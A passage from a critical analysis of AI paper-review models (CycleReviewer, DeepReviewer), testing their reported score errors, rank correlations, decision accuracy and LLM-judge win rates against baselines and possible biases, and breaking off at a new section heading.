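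Next to this table, Weng and colleagues state that CycleReviewer reduced the squared error by 48.77% and the absolute error by 26.89%. The numbers in the table give smaller reductions:

$$\frac{2.34-1.43}{2.34} = 38.9\% \qquad \frac{1.16-0.92}{1.16} = 20.7\%$$

Rounding can't explain the gap. Weng and colleagues also measured CycleReviewer against the average of all the human reviewers, leaving none out, and got errors of 1.25 and 0.87. Even those figures, which aren't comparable with the human ones, would give reductions of only 46.6% and 25.0%. The published version repeats the claimed reductions of 48.77% and 26.89% beside the same numbers. The abstract in the proceedings entry includes the 26.89% but not the 48.77%, and the 26.89% also appears in their conference slides.

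### Other reviewers as a stand-in for the truth

The method of comparing one reviewer with the average of the others comes from Su, Zhang and colleagues, *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024). They asked authors at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to rank their own submissions, then tested whether adjusting review scores to fit those rankings made the scores more accurate. To measure accuracy, they picked one score per paper at random and used the average of the remaining scores as a proxy for the paper's true score.

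Let *ŷ* be any estimate of a paper's score, *θ* the true score, and *y′* the average of the other reviewers' ratings. If those ratings are right on average and independent of the estimate, then

$$E(\hat{y}-y')^2 = E(\hat{y}-\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y')$$

The measured error on the left is larger than the real error because the proxy has random errors too. But the extra amount, Var(*y′*), is the same for every estimate, so it cancels when two squared errors are compared. If CycleReviewer's measured squared error is 0.91 lower than a human reviewer's, its real squared error is also about 0.91 lower. This works only for squared error. For absolute error, Su and colleagues show only that the measured figure is too large, so the 26.89% in the abstract would have weaker support even if the arithmetic were right.

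The preprint also has a mistake in its formula for the proxy, which takes the maximum of the other reviewers' ratings, although the next sentence describes an average. With ratings of 3, 6, 6 and 8, the reviewer who gave the 8 would have an error of 2 points using the maximum and 3 using the average. The derivation in the appendix uses the average, and the published version corrects the formula. The size of the human error in Review-5k also fits an average. The squared error of 2.34 and absolute error of 1.16 are close to the 2.57 and 1.26 that Su and colleagues found at ICML 2023.

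Su and colleagues describe a paper's "true score" as the average rating that a very large number of reviewers, say 1,000, would give it, and distinguish this from the paper's intrinsic merit. If an AI reviewer caught a mistake that nearly all of those reviewers would miss, and gave the paper a 3, it would therefore have a large error.

The independence of ICLR ratings is also doubtful, because reviewers could read one another's reviews before their ratings on OpenReview became final. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) examined score changes at ICLR 2024 and 2025, and found that the strongest predictors of a change were the reviewer's initial score and the co-reviewers' ratings. If reviewers move their scores towards one another's, each score ends up closer to the average of the rest, which would make human reviewers look more accurate in the comparison with CycleReviewer.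 Any mistake that spread during the discussion would also become part of the "true" score.

### Giving every paper the same rating

Suppose that each rating is the paper's true score plus a random error. Let *s*² be the variance of those errors, which measures how much reviewers of the same paper disagree, and let *t*² be the variance of the true scores, which measures how much papers differ from one another. With *n* reviewers per paper, the average of the other *n* − 1 has an error variance of *s*²/(*n* − 1). The expected squared error of one human reviewer is then

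$$s^2 + \frac{s^2}{n-1}$$

Now take a program that doesn't read the papers and gives all of them the average rating for the conference. Its expected squared error is

$$t^2 + \frac{s^2}{n-1}$$

The second term is the same in both, so the program beats the human reviewer whenever *t*² is smaller than *s*², that is, whenever papers differ from one another less than opinions about a single paper do. This was already true at NeurIPS in 2014, where the estimates by Cortes and Lawrence amount to a *t*² of 1.28 and an *s*² of 1.51.

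The same quantities can be estimated for Review-5k. With four reviewers per paper, a human error of 2.34 implies that *s*² is 2.34 × 3/4, or 1.755. According to Paper Copilot, accepted papers at ICLR 2024 had an average rating of 6.44 with a standard deviation of 0.70, and rejected papers had an average of 4.73 with a standard deviation of 0.94. The test set's average of 5.53 implies that about 47% of its papers were accepted, if it contains no withdrawn papers. With that mixture, the papers' average ratings have a variance of about 1.43. (CycleReviewer's squared error is also 1.43, by coincidence.) Reviewer error that remains after averaging four ratings accounts for 1.755/4, or 0.44, of that variance, which leaves about 0.99 for *t*², the variance between papers.

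| How each paper gets its rating | Expected squared error | With four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | *s*² + *s*²/(*n* − 1) | 2.34 |
| The same average rating for all papers | *t*² + *s*²/(*n* − 1) | 1.57 |
| CycleReviewer | as reported | 1.43 |
| One human reviewer, pulled towards the average | *s*²*t*²/(*s*² + *t*²) + *s*²/(*n* − 1) | 1.22 |
| The true score | *s*²/(*n* − 1) | 0.59 |

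A program that gave every paper the same score would have had a squared error of 1.57, a third lower than the human reviewer's. If errors follow a bell curve, its absolute error would have been about 1.0, also lower than the human reviewer's 1.16. CycleReviewer did slightly better than this program. Someone who knew every true score would have had a squared error 0.98 lower than the program's, and CycleReviewer's was lower by about a seventh of that amount.

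These figures are estimates, and other reasonable assumptions are more favorable to CycleReviewer. With three reviewers per paper, the constant rating has an error of about 1.69. With four reviewers and the spread of all ICLR 2024 submissions, including withdrawn ones, the error is about 1.73. CycleReviewer would then have closed a quarter of the distance or slightly more. In each case, the constant rating still has a much lower error than the human reviewer.

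The table's fourth row shows why human reviewers do so badly on this measure. A reviewer who thinks a paper deserves an 8 will give it an 8. Someone who only wanted to be close to the other reviewers would allow for the chance of being too enthusiastic and give it about 6.4. That adjustment adds no knowledge of the paper, but it would lower one human's error from 2.34 to about 1.22, below CycleReviewer's. CycleReviewer could learn where ICLR ratings usually fall from 4,189 papers. It also averages several simulated ratings, which removes some of the random variation. The average of two human reviewers' ratings, measured against three others, would have an error of about 1.46.

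*Style over Substance?* (2026) has the same weakness. It tested three prompted reviewers on 504 papers from ICLR 2026, again with one human reviewer held out and the mean of the others as the reference. The measure was 1 minus the distance between the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 and the human reviewers 0.835, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lower, at 0.811 and 0.791. The average ratings of papers at ICLR 2026 had a standard deviation of only 1.15 points, according to Paper Copilot, so giving every paper the conference average would score about 0.9 on this measure, if the 504 papers are typical. An AI reviewer therefore doesn't need training on reviews to beat a human on such a test.

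### Whether the ratings separate better papers from worse ones

To address the suspicion that CycleReviewer simply gives middling scores, Weng and colleagues compare the distribution of its ratings with that of human ratings in an appendix to the preprint. For both the model and the humans, the lowest ratings in each panel cluster around 3, 5 and 6, and the highest around 6 and 8. All but a few papers have average ratings between 4 and 7. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model makes real judgments.

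The histograms alone can't support that conclusion. Shuffling the human ratings at random among the papers would leave the distribution unchanged, but the ratings would no longer have any connection to the papers. The histograms are more informative when combined with the score error. Shuffled ratings would have a squared error of about 3, twice that of the constant rating. CycleReviewer's error of 1.43 is far below 3, so if its ratings do vary as widely as human ones, many of its high ratings must have gone to papers that humans also rated highly.

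How strong the connection is depends on the spread of its ratings. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. To have an error of 1.43 where a constant rating gets 1.57, CycleReviewer's ratings need a correlation with the other reviewers' average of at least

$$\sqrt{1-\frac{1.43}{1.57}} \approx 0.30$$

That minimum applies if its average ratings stay close together. If they vary as widely as the human averages, the correlation would have to be about 0.5.

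*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports human figures for the same conference, based on a sample of 200 papers from ICLR 2024. One reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.412 with the mean of the others. A model trained only to predict scores reached 0.330, and the AI Scientist's prompted reviewer reached 0.161. Human reviewers therefore had the highest correlation, although a constant rating would beat them on score error. CycleReviewer's published errors are compatible with a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5, so it may judge the relative merit of papers somewhat worse or somewhat better than one human reviewer.

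Weng and colleagues report no rank correlation that would settle this. Later figures from Zhu and colleagues imply one of about 0.34 on ICLR 2024 papers, but for a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of CycleReviewer, so the result may not hold for the larger one.

Other models have had moderate score errors and still been poor at telling papers apart. *Paper Circle* (2026) tested several open-weight models on scoring ICLR submissions. The best at predicting the overall rating, gpt-oss-120b, had a mean absolute error of 1.68, and its error on contribution, which ICLR reviewers rate from 1 to 4, was 0.62. For all the models, correlations with human scores were generally below 0.25. *Style over Substance?* also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less impressive at telling papers apart than its score error suggests. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, the model would rate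 the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Accept-or-reject decisions

CycleReviewer's accept-or-reject decisions are better evidence of its ability than its score error. The test set had roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so a program that gave every paper the same decision would have been right about half the time. CycleReviewer was right 74.24% of the time. SEA had done worse than such a program on papers from the same conference.

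A single human reviewer matched the decision slightly more often, 75.40% of the time, but the area chair saw that reviewer's rating before deciding, so the human was partly predicting the effect of their own vote. Suppose that ratings follow a bell curve with the variances estimated above, and that the conference accepts the half of the test papers with the highest average ratings. A reviewer on the panel would then agree with the decision about 76% of the time, close to the reported figure, and a reviewer from outside the panel only about 67% of the time. By this rough calculation, CycleReviewer predicted decisions better than a human reviewer who also had no influence on them.

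CycleReviewer's decisions were more accurate than its ratings would suggest. Under the same assumptions, 74% accuracy would require a correlation of about 0.7 with the panel's average rating, but the score errors point to 0.5 or less. The senior reviewer's verdict may draw on more than the ratings, since it comes after all the written reviews.

Another possible explanation is that the text of some papers revealed the decision. ICLR's template prints "Published as a conference paper" on the final version of an accepted paper, which also has the authors' names and often an acknowledgments section. Weng and colleagues took papers from arXiv and OpenReview after the decisions. They describe removing acknowledgments and hidden comments from the papers in Research-14k, the dataset for their paper-writing model, but describe no such step for Review-5k. The file format could also be a clue if LaTeX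 source is more often available for accepted papers. The published results can't show whether CycleReviewer used such clues. Testing it on submissions from a later year, in the form in which reviewers first received them, would remove these clues.

The smaller version did not match this accuracy in later tests. Zhu and colleagues report that DeepReviewer made correct decisions on 64.06% of the papers in their own ICLR 2024 set, more than any system they compared it with, including the 70-billion-parameter CycleReviewer.

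### The revised claim

Weng and colleagues toned down their conclusions between the preprint and the published version but kept the numbers. The preprint said that CycleReviewer surpassed human experts in the consistency of its scores. The published conclusion claims only that it was more consistent than the general-purpose models, and the abstract speaks of its potential to "assist" expert evaluation. Weng and colleagues also added a caution that their metrics "focus on score consistency rather than capturing the full complexity of expert review". Consistency is a fair description of what CycleReviewer achieved, since its ratings are usually within about a point of what a panel of ICLR reviewers would give and differ less from the panel's than a single reviewer's do.

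CycleReviewer could be useful to a conference even if it judges papers no better than a human. In the preprint, Weng and colleagues suggest that senior area chairs could ask for a second look when its score differs greatly from an area chair's recommendation, and that organizers could use it to decide which papers need an extra reviewer. These proposals closely follow those Su and colleagues had made for scores adjusted by authors' rankings. However, the model's license forbids its use in real peer review, and a large gap between its score and the recommendation would often come from ordinary disagreement among the humans.

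The score error also doesn't reflect some serious gaps in what the model can examine. CycleReviewer reads only text, so it doesn't see a paper's figures. It also can't look up literature, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard for the model to judge the novelty of recent papers and may lead to incorrect references. Because most ICLR papers get average ratings between 4 and 7, a model could miss a misleading graph, or fail to recognize that someone had published the same idea a month earlier, and still give a rating within a point of the human average.

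## DeepReviewer, 2025: training on reconstructed reasoning

CycleReviewer generates a set of reviews directly from a paper, because it was trained on papers paired with their reviews. A published review contains a reviewer's conclusions but little of the work behind them. If a review calls an idea incremental, readers can't tell whether the reviewer spent an hour searching the literature or remembered one similar paper. A model trained on such reviews learns to call ideas incremental without searching the literature.

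Zhu and Weng, who had both worked on CycleReviewer, and their colleagues had other language models write out the steps a careful reviewer might have taken for each paper. They then trained DeepReviewer to write such steps before its verdict. No reviewer had recorded these steps, so the models reconstructed them with access to the finished reviews.

Zhu and colleagues describe the process as a chain:

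$$q \rightarrow z_1 \rightarrow z_2 \rightarrow z_3 \rightarrow (s, a)$$

Here *q* is the paper, *z*₁ is a check of its novelty, *z*₂ is a set of simulated reviews, and *z*₃ is a check of the criticisms in those reviews. The chain ends with a written assessment *s* and the scores *a*. The probability of a given score is then

$$p(a \mid q) \propto \int p(a \mid z_{1:3}, q) \prod_{t=1}^{3} p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, q)\, dZ$$

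The integral covers every chain of reasoning the model could write, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. When reviewing a paper, DeepReviewer writes a single chain and then the scores that follow from it. Training uses the same supervised fine-tuning as before, on much longer texts.

### Building DeepReview-13K

Zhu and colleagues started with 18,976 submissions to ICLR 2024 and 2025, along with their reviews, scores, discussions, meta-reviews and decisions. The finished training set, DeepReview-13K, has 13,378 samples, 4,131 from 2024 and 9,247 from 2025. Another 1,286 papers make up the test set, DeepReview-Bench.

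Several models produced the text for each sample. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking is a Google model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Stage | Task | Model or tool |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty check | Write three research questions about the paper | Qwen-2.5-72B |
| | Analyze the paper's motivation, ideas, methods and experiments | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
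| | Turn the questions into search terms | Qwen-2.5-3B |
| | Find about 60 related papers | Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers |
| | Pick the ten most relevant and write a report | Two models from OpenScholar, a system for answering questions from the literature |
| Simulated reviews | Rewrite each human review with the help of the authors' reply | Qwen-2.5-72B |
| Verification | Check each criticism against the paper | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
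| | Write a new meta-review | Qwen |
| Quality control | Remove incomplete or contradictory samples | Qwen-2.5-72B |

During training, the literature report in the novelty check also includes works that the human reviewers cited, so it may contain a crucial earlier paper because a reviewer knew about it. When DeepReviewer reviews a new paper, its own search has to find such a paper.

In the verification stage, Gemini quotes each criticism, collects relevant passages from the paper, and labels the criticism valid, partially valid or invalid, with high, medium or low confidence. Qwen then combines these results with the original meta-review and the reviewers' comments. This addresses a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning, which treats a mistaken criticism as a correct answer. But Gemini's instructions say that every weakness "must be supported by specific evidence from the paper", which could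 push the model to find support for a weak criticism instead of discarding it. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many criticisms Gemini labeled invalid, or how often a human expert would have agreed with its labels.

For quality control, Qwen checks that no field is empty and that the reasoning doesn't contradict the final evaluation. A false criticism can therefore pass if the rest of the sample is consistent with it. Qwen also wrote much of the text it checks.

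### Hindsight from the authors' replies

For the simulated reviews, Qwen receives the original review and the authors' reply, but not the paper. Its instructions are to drop "confirmed misunderstandings", make vague criticisms specific, and add about 500 words of suggestions. It must write "as the original reviewer who has NOT seen any response" and never hint that a reply exists.

Suppose a reviewer wrote, "The experiments lack a baseline," and the authors replied that they had since compared their method with a particular rival method on a particular dataset. Qwen can turn the complaint into a recommendation to run that comparison. This is more useful to an author than the original comment, and if the rival method is an obvious choice for the topic, DeepReviewer can learn to suggest it after reading only the paper.

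The paper often won't contain enough information for that. Zhu and colleagues say the rewriting draws on experimental results, proofs and implementation details from the replies. DeepReviewer has to predict the resulting text from a paper that may lack those details, so the training can reward specific guesses. A model trained this way may write confident technical advice even when it has no grounds for it. The verification stage might catch some details that appear only in the replies, but Zhu and colleagues did not test how often such details remained in the training data.

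The replies also come from people who want their paper accepted. A good reply can expose a reviewer's misreading, and removing that criticism improves the training data. But a persuasive, wrong reply can get a sound criticism removed, because Qwen isn't given the paper to check the reply against. Gemini is given the paper in the next stage, but it checks only the criticisms that remain.

Gemini was also given the review opinions in advance, along with a summary of the paper, but its instructions were to write the analysis "as if reading complete academic manuscripts directly" and never mention the reviews. The result looks like reasoning towards a judgment, although Gemini already had the judgment when it wrote it. Training on these analyses may still teach DeepReviewer to look at useful things, but it can't teach the model how an expert came to notice a flaw, because nobody observed that.

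Zhu and colleagues used LaTeX source from arXiv where they could, so this dataset probably also pairs some reviews with later, revised versions of the papers. The verification stage may partly repair this mismatch. If the authors had already added a baseline that a reviewer said was missing, Gemini could find it in the text and label the complaint invalid, but the human scores would still refer to the earlier version.

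### Training and the three modes

DeepReviewer-14B started as Phi-4, an open-weight Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues trained all of the parameters on eight graphics processors for 23,500 steps of 16 examples each, or 376,000 examples in total. Each paper came up about 28 times on average, compared with 12 for CycleReviewer. The papers average about 10,000 tokens, and the training window held 40,000 tokens for the paper and the output together. Zhu and colleagues cut longer samples at random.

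They prepared the samples in three forms, with different amounts of reasoning, so that a user can choose how much the model writes:

| Mode | Steps before the final review and scores | Approximate output |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | None | 3,000 tokens |
| Standard | Simulated reviews and verification | 8,000 tokens |
| Best | Novelty check with a literature search, simulated reviews and verification | 14,500 tokens |

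Comparing the modes gives the most direct evidence of what the reasoning adds when the model reviews a paper. Going from Fast to Best raised the rank correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.326 to 0.355, with almost five times as much text. In Standard mode, users can set the number of simulated reviewers from one to six. More reviewers generally reduced the score error, but results were less regular with numbers other than four, probably because most training papers had about four reviews.

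Training on the reconstructed reasoning could also have improved Fast mode, in which case the comparison would understate the value of that training. Zhu and colleagues could have tested this by training another copy of Phi-4 on the same papers with only the original reviews. They report no such experiment, so it is unclear how much the reconstructed reasoning contributes to DeepReviewer's performance.

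### Learning the scale and telling papers apart

Zhu and colleagues compared DeepReviewer's Best mode with two smaller versions of CycleReviewer and with several prompted reviewers. The prompted models used either the AI Scientist's review procedure or AgentReview, which uses language models to simulate the people in a review process. The table shows some of these comparisons.

| | MSE, 2024 | MSE, 2025 | Rank correlation, 2024 | Rank correlation, 2025 |
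|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with AgentReview | 1.95 | 2.00 | 0.354 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with AI Scientist | 4.16 | 4.77 | 0.326 | 0.324 |
| CycleReviewer-70B | 2.49 | 2.43 | 0.336 | 0.267 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.356 | 0.405 |

DeepReviewer's squared error on ICLR 2024 papers is 47% lower than CycleReviewer-70B's, but its rank correlation is only 0.02 higher. With about 650 papers, a correlation of this size has a standard error of roughly 0.035, so the difference in ranking could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-V3, which was not fine-tuned on reviews, ranked the 2024 papers about as well as either model.

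A short calculation separates the two kinds of improvement. If a system's ratings have a correlation *r* with the human averages, and the human averages have a variance of σ², then shifting and stretching the system's ratings in the best possible way would give a squared error of

$$\sigma^2(1-r^2)$$

The figures from Paper Copilot used earlier for ICLR 2024, with 43.7% of papers accepted as in this test set, give a variance of about 1.43. Using the rank correlations as a stand-in for *r* gives these estimates:

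| ICLR 2024 | Reported MSE | Estimated MSE after ideal rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with AI Scientist | 4.16 | 1.28 |
| CycleReviewer-70B | 2.49 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with AgentReview | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 1.31 | 1.25 |

Rescaling wouldn't change the order of the papers, but it would cut DeepReviewer's advantage over CycleReviewer-70B from 1.17 points to about 0.02. On the 2024 papers, almost all of the gain in score error therefore comes from using the rating scale as ICLR reviewers do. A program that gave every paper the average rating would have an error of 1.43, the variance of the ratings. DeepReviewer does slightly better than that, and CycleReviewer-70B does much worse.

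Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, showed that this kind of correction can be made without any training. They had GPT-4o mini rate 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions from their titles and abstracts, and counted an average human rating of 6 or more as an acceptance. The model rated nearly every paper above that cutoff, and its agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.004. When Huang and Zhou moved the model's cutoff so that it rejected the same share of papers as the humans, kappa rose to 0.112, though the model's ranking of the papers stayed the same. The correction requires knowing roughly how many papers to reject.

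The ICLR 2025 results are better evidence that DeepReviewer can distinguish stronger papers from weaker ones. Its rank correlation was 0.405, compared with 0.267 for CycleReviewer-70B, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. In 64.0% of paired comparisons, DeepReviewer gave the higher rating to the paper that humans preferred, compared with 59.3% for CycleReviewer-70B. However, DeepReviewer was trained on more than 9,000 papers from ICLR 2025, while CycleReviewer was trained only on reviews from 2024. Some of DeepReviewer's advantage may come from training on the topics and reviewers' tastes of 2025.

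To make the comparison fairer, Zhu and colleagues trained another DeepReviewer on 2024 papers only. On the 2024 test papers, its squared error was 1.44, compared with 2.49 for CycleReviewer-70B, and its rank correlation was 0.361, compared with 0.336. The two models' decisions were almost equally accurate, at 63.07% and 63.04%. With equal data, the clear gain is again in the score error. The rank correlation for soundness improved more, from 0.232 to 0.309, which would be consistent with checking criticisms against the paper being helpful. (The presentation row in the same table repeats the correlations for contribution, so it is probably a copying error.) Zhu and colleagues did not report the 2024-only model's results on ICLR 2025 papers, which would show whether its advantage carries over to a new year.

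The prompted reviewers' correlations are much less certain. Zhu and colleagues don't state how many papers each prompted system reviewed, but their percentages suggest samples of about 100. DeepSeek-V3's decision accuracies with AgentReview, 41.05% and 31.40%, fit 39 of 95 papers and 27 of 86. At that size, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1. Chance may therefore explain some or all of the fall from 0.354 to 0.120, and of DeepReviewer's lead over DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The table also gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same 2025 correlation, −0.0219, under both review procedures, which suggests another copying error.

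DeepReviewer seems to rank papers somewhat less well than a single human reviewer does. Huang and Zhou found that one ICLR 2025 reviewer's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.445 with the average of the others. DeepReviewer's correlation of 0.405 is with the average of all the reviewers, which is a steadier target because it includes one more rating. Adjusting for this with Huang and Zhou's estimates of reviewer agreement lowers it to about 0.38. On ICLR 2024 papers, DeepReviewer's 0.356 was also below the human figure of 0.412 in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, though that study used a different kind of correlation and a smaller sample.

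DeepReviewer is also not clearly better than the largest CycleReviewer. Weng and colleagues reported that their 123-billion-parameter model had a squared error of 1.25 and got 74% of decisions right. As with DeepReviewer, the error was measured against the average of all human reviewers. Their test papers came from ICLR 2024 but were not the set used for DeepReviewer, and Zhu and colleagues tested only the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of CycleReviewer. DeepReviewer's achievement is a similar score error with a model about a ninth of the size. *ReviewGrounder* (2026), in which another team introduces a rival system, reports a similar error of 1.44 for a DeepReviewer model.

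### Decisions and the option of rejecting everything

DeepReviewer matched ICLR's accept-or-reject decision for 64.06% of the 2024 test papers and 68.78% of those from 2025. Rejecting every paper would have matched 56.3% of the decisions in 2024 and 68.9% in 2025. DeepReviewer was therefore almost 8 percentage points more accurate than that baseline in 2024, but slightly less accurate in 2025.

No system in the 2025 comparison was more accurate than simply rejecting every paper. CycleReviewer-70B was right 67.82% of the time, and the best prompted reviewer was right 61.39% of the time. Huang and Zhou found the same on the full set of ICLR 2025 submissions, where none of their methods reached the 59.5% accuracy of rejecting every paper.

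Even so, DeepReviewer's 2025 decisions give some information about which papers were accepted. Zhu and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.623, apparently macro F1, which averages separate scores for accepted and rejected papers. Rejecting every paper would average 0.408, from 0.816 on rejected papers and 0 on accepted ones.

The published accuracy, F1 score and acceptance rate together make it possible to estimate the individual results for the 634 papers:

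| | ICLR accepted | ICLR rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer accepted | 86 | 87 |
| DeepReviewer rejected | 111 | 350 |

DeepReviewer accepted 173 papers, of which ICLR had accepted 86 and rejected 87. Its accuracy is about the same as if it had rejected every paper, because the 86 correct acceptances are offset by the 87 wrong ones. But a random selection of 173 papers would have included only about 54 that ICLR accepted. An area chair looking for promising papers would therefore find its list useful, but a conference that used it to make decisions would reject more than half of the papers it now accepts.

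By the same calculation, CycleReviewer-70B accepted about 19% of the 2025 papers, including 29% of those that ICLR had accepted, compared with 44% for DeepReviewer. *Re2* (2025) reported a similar difference in a separate test. DeepReviewer-14B had high recall (the share of accepted papers that it found) and a high F1 score, while the 8-billion-parameter CycleReviewer and OpenReviewer accepted fewer papers but were right about a larger share of them.

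As with Review-5k, the text of some papers may reveal the decision. These results make it less likely that DeepReviewer learned to rely on such clues, since its decisions should then have been much more accurate.

### The win rates and the judge

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues report that DeepReviewer had win rates of 88.21% against OpenAI's o1 and 80.20% against DeepSeek-R1, both of which used the AI Scientist's procedure. An LLM judge compared pairs of written reviews of ICLR 2024 papers. Such a test is needed because, as *Beyond Rating* (2026) warns, accurate scores don't guarantee a useful review.

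The results differ a great deal between criteria. Each cell gives DeepReviewer's wins and losses in percent, and the remainder are ties.

| Opponent, ICLR 2024 | Overall | Constructive value | Analytical depth | Technical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 88.2 / 6.6 | 89.8 / 6.7 | 87.7 / 6.7 | 25.1 / 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.2 / 16.8 | 89.2 / 7.8 | 74.5 / 13.7 | 26.5 / 18.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 59.4 / 25.7 | 53.5 / 17.8 | 53.5 / 20.8 | 18.8 / 20.8 |
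| CycleReviewer-70B | 98.3 / 1.1 | 98.3 / 1.1 | 98.9 / 0.0 | 79.4 / 0.0 |

DeepReviewer's large wins over the prompted reviewers were on constructive value and analytical depth. On technical accuracy, which covers whether a review's claims match the paper, most comparisons with o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were ties. The training data helps explain the difference. Qwen had added long, specific suggestions to the human reviews, and the judge was instructed to assess how actionable and specific the feedback was. A review with more suggestions can win on that criterion even if some of them are wrong or unnecessary.

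The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which had also written the paper analyses and verification steps in DeepReviewer's training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied the effect of using one model for both tasks. They trained copies of the same small model on answers from different large models, then had the large models judge the copies against one another. Most of the judges favored the copy trained on their own answers.

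Li and colleagues measure the bias as the percentage by which a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both judges. If the teacher gives it 62% and the other judge 38%, the average is 50% and the bias is 24%. For copies of Mistral-7B taught by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the bias was 23.6%. Every pair that included Gemini showed a bias of 16% or more, while the pair of GPT-4o and Llama showed almost none.

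Several of their findings apply to DeepReviewer. The bias was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, the method Zhu and colleagues used. It grew with the share of training text written by the judge, with no safe minimum. It was also larger for subjective qualities than for objective ones. The judges couldn't reliably recognize answers from their own student models, so hiding which system wrote a review doesn't solve the problem. Removing stylistic habits from the answers reduced the bias, which suggests that the judges were responding partly to a familiar style.

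As a rough guide, if Gemini's bias towards DeepReviewer were 23.6%, an unrelated judge would give DeepReviewer a win rate of about 55% against o1 instead of 88%, and about 50% against DeepSeek-R1 instead of 80%. The real bias is probably smaller, because Gemini wrote only part of the training data. The judge compared summaries, strengths, weaknesses and suggestions, and in the training data these came mainly from Qwen's rewriting of human reviews, so Gemini influenced them less directly.

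Zhu and colleagues respond to the concern about self-preference by citing how Gemini judged its own reviews against DeepReviewer's. It preferred DeepReviewer's in 59.4% of comparisons and its own in 25.7%. They call this "self-critical" and take it as support for the judge's objectivity. The result does show that Gemini doesn't simply favor its own reviews. But DeepReviewer was trained partly on Gemini's text, so the result can't show how Gemini judges reviews from an unrelated model such as o1.

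The rest of the table gives some reason for doubt. Gemini's reviews did better against DeepReviewer than any other system's, although its ratings were the worst in the 2024 comparison, with a squared error of 4.93 and a rank correlation of 0.075. One would expect this if the judge liked reviews that resembled its own, but it isn't proof of bias, because a model may write good criticism and still give poor ratings.

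Results from a second judge support Zhu and colleagues somewhat better. The published version of their paper adds 100 papers from each of three conferences that weren't in the training data, on machine learning, computer vision and computational linguistics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later and stronger model, preferred DeepReviewer to DeepSeek-R1 in 83% to 88% of comparisons and to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 69% to 90%. Li and colleagues found a bias of only 2.8% when the judge came from the same family as the teacher but a different generation, so a shared style probably explains less of these results. On technical accuracy, the lead over Claude was again much narrower, for example 37% to 32% on the machine learning papers.

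Both judges were still Gemini models, and no human experts compared the reviews. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that DeepReviewer's criticisms are more often correct than those of the prompted reviewers of early 2025, though they are fair evidence that it writes fuller reviews with more advice.

Zhu and colleagues gave the system to about 100 human reviewers, who were handling several hundred submissions to a workshop on world models at ICLR 2025. The reviewers could use it to find related literature and relevant passages in the papers. It didn't write or change their reviews, and Zhu and colleagues report no measurements of whether it helped. Other organizers would need written consent to do the same, because the *DeepReviewer License* forbids official reviewing without it. The license also requires users to label the output as AI-generated.

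### DeepReviewer's review of the CycleReviewer paper

Zhu and colleagues print one complete example, a Best-mode review of the *CycleResearcher* paper, which was not in the training set. DeepReviewer rated the paper 6, close to the human average, and raised the same concerns as the human reviewers about other fields, computing power and misuse. Zhu and colleagues call the resemblance "undeniably impressive".

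The six weaknesses listed in the review are all requests for more detailed discussion, for example of bias in the data, the prompts or the method's limitations. None is an objection to a result, and many would apply to almost any paper about an AI system that writes text.

Under strengths, DeepReviewer repeats the claim that CycleReviewer's mean absolute error was 26.89% lower than that of individual reviewers, although the paper's own table gives 20.7%. DeepReviewer's verification step was unlikely to catch the discrepancy, because Zhu and colleagues designed it to check the weaknesses that reviewers allege, not the claims they accept as strengths.

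## Trained reviewers as judges of AI-written papers, 2024–2025

An AI reviewer that accepts reported results without checking them is a bigger problem when another model has written the paper. Weng and colleagues built CycleReviewer to judge AI-written papers, as the reward model for their paper-writing model, CycleResearcher. Each round of training needed scores for about 4,000 drafts, far too many for a panel of people to read. From 2025, other teams used DeepReviewer to compare finished papers by different AI systems. In some of these projects people also judged the papers, so the model's judgments can be compared with theirs.

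### Learning to write a paper

Weng and colleagues first trained CycleResearcher on Research-14k, a dataset of papers from conferences such as ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML between 2022 and 2024. They found LaTeX files for 14,911 accepted papers and, after filtering, kept 12,696 for training and 802 later ones for testing. The model receives the abstracts of the works that a paper cites and has to produce the paper, alternating between planning and writing. For example, it outlines the motivation and main idea before it writes the title, abstract, introduction and method. Mistral-Large-2 extracted the training outlines from the finished papers.

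Weng and colleagues trained versions of CycleResearcher with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters, none of which can run an experiment. They state openly that they required CycleResearcher to invent its experimental results to speed up training. They also give one example with real experiments, in which OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the code for CycleResearcher's plan. This example took six hours on one graphics processor and cost about $20, which would be expensive for thousands of drafts.

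### Three drafts and a preference

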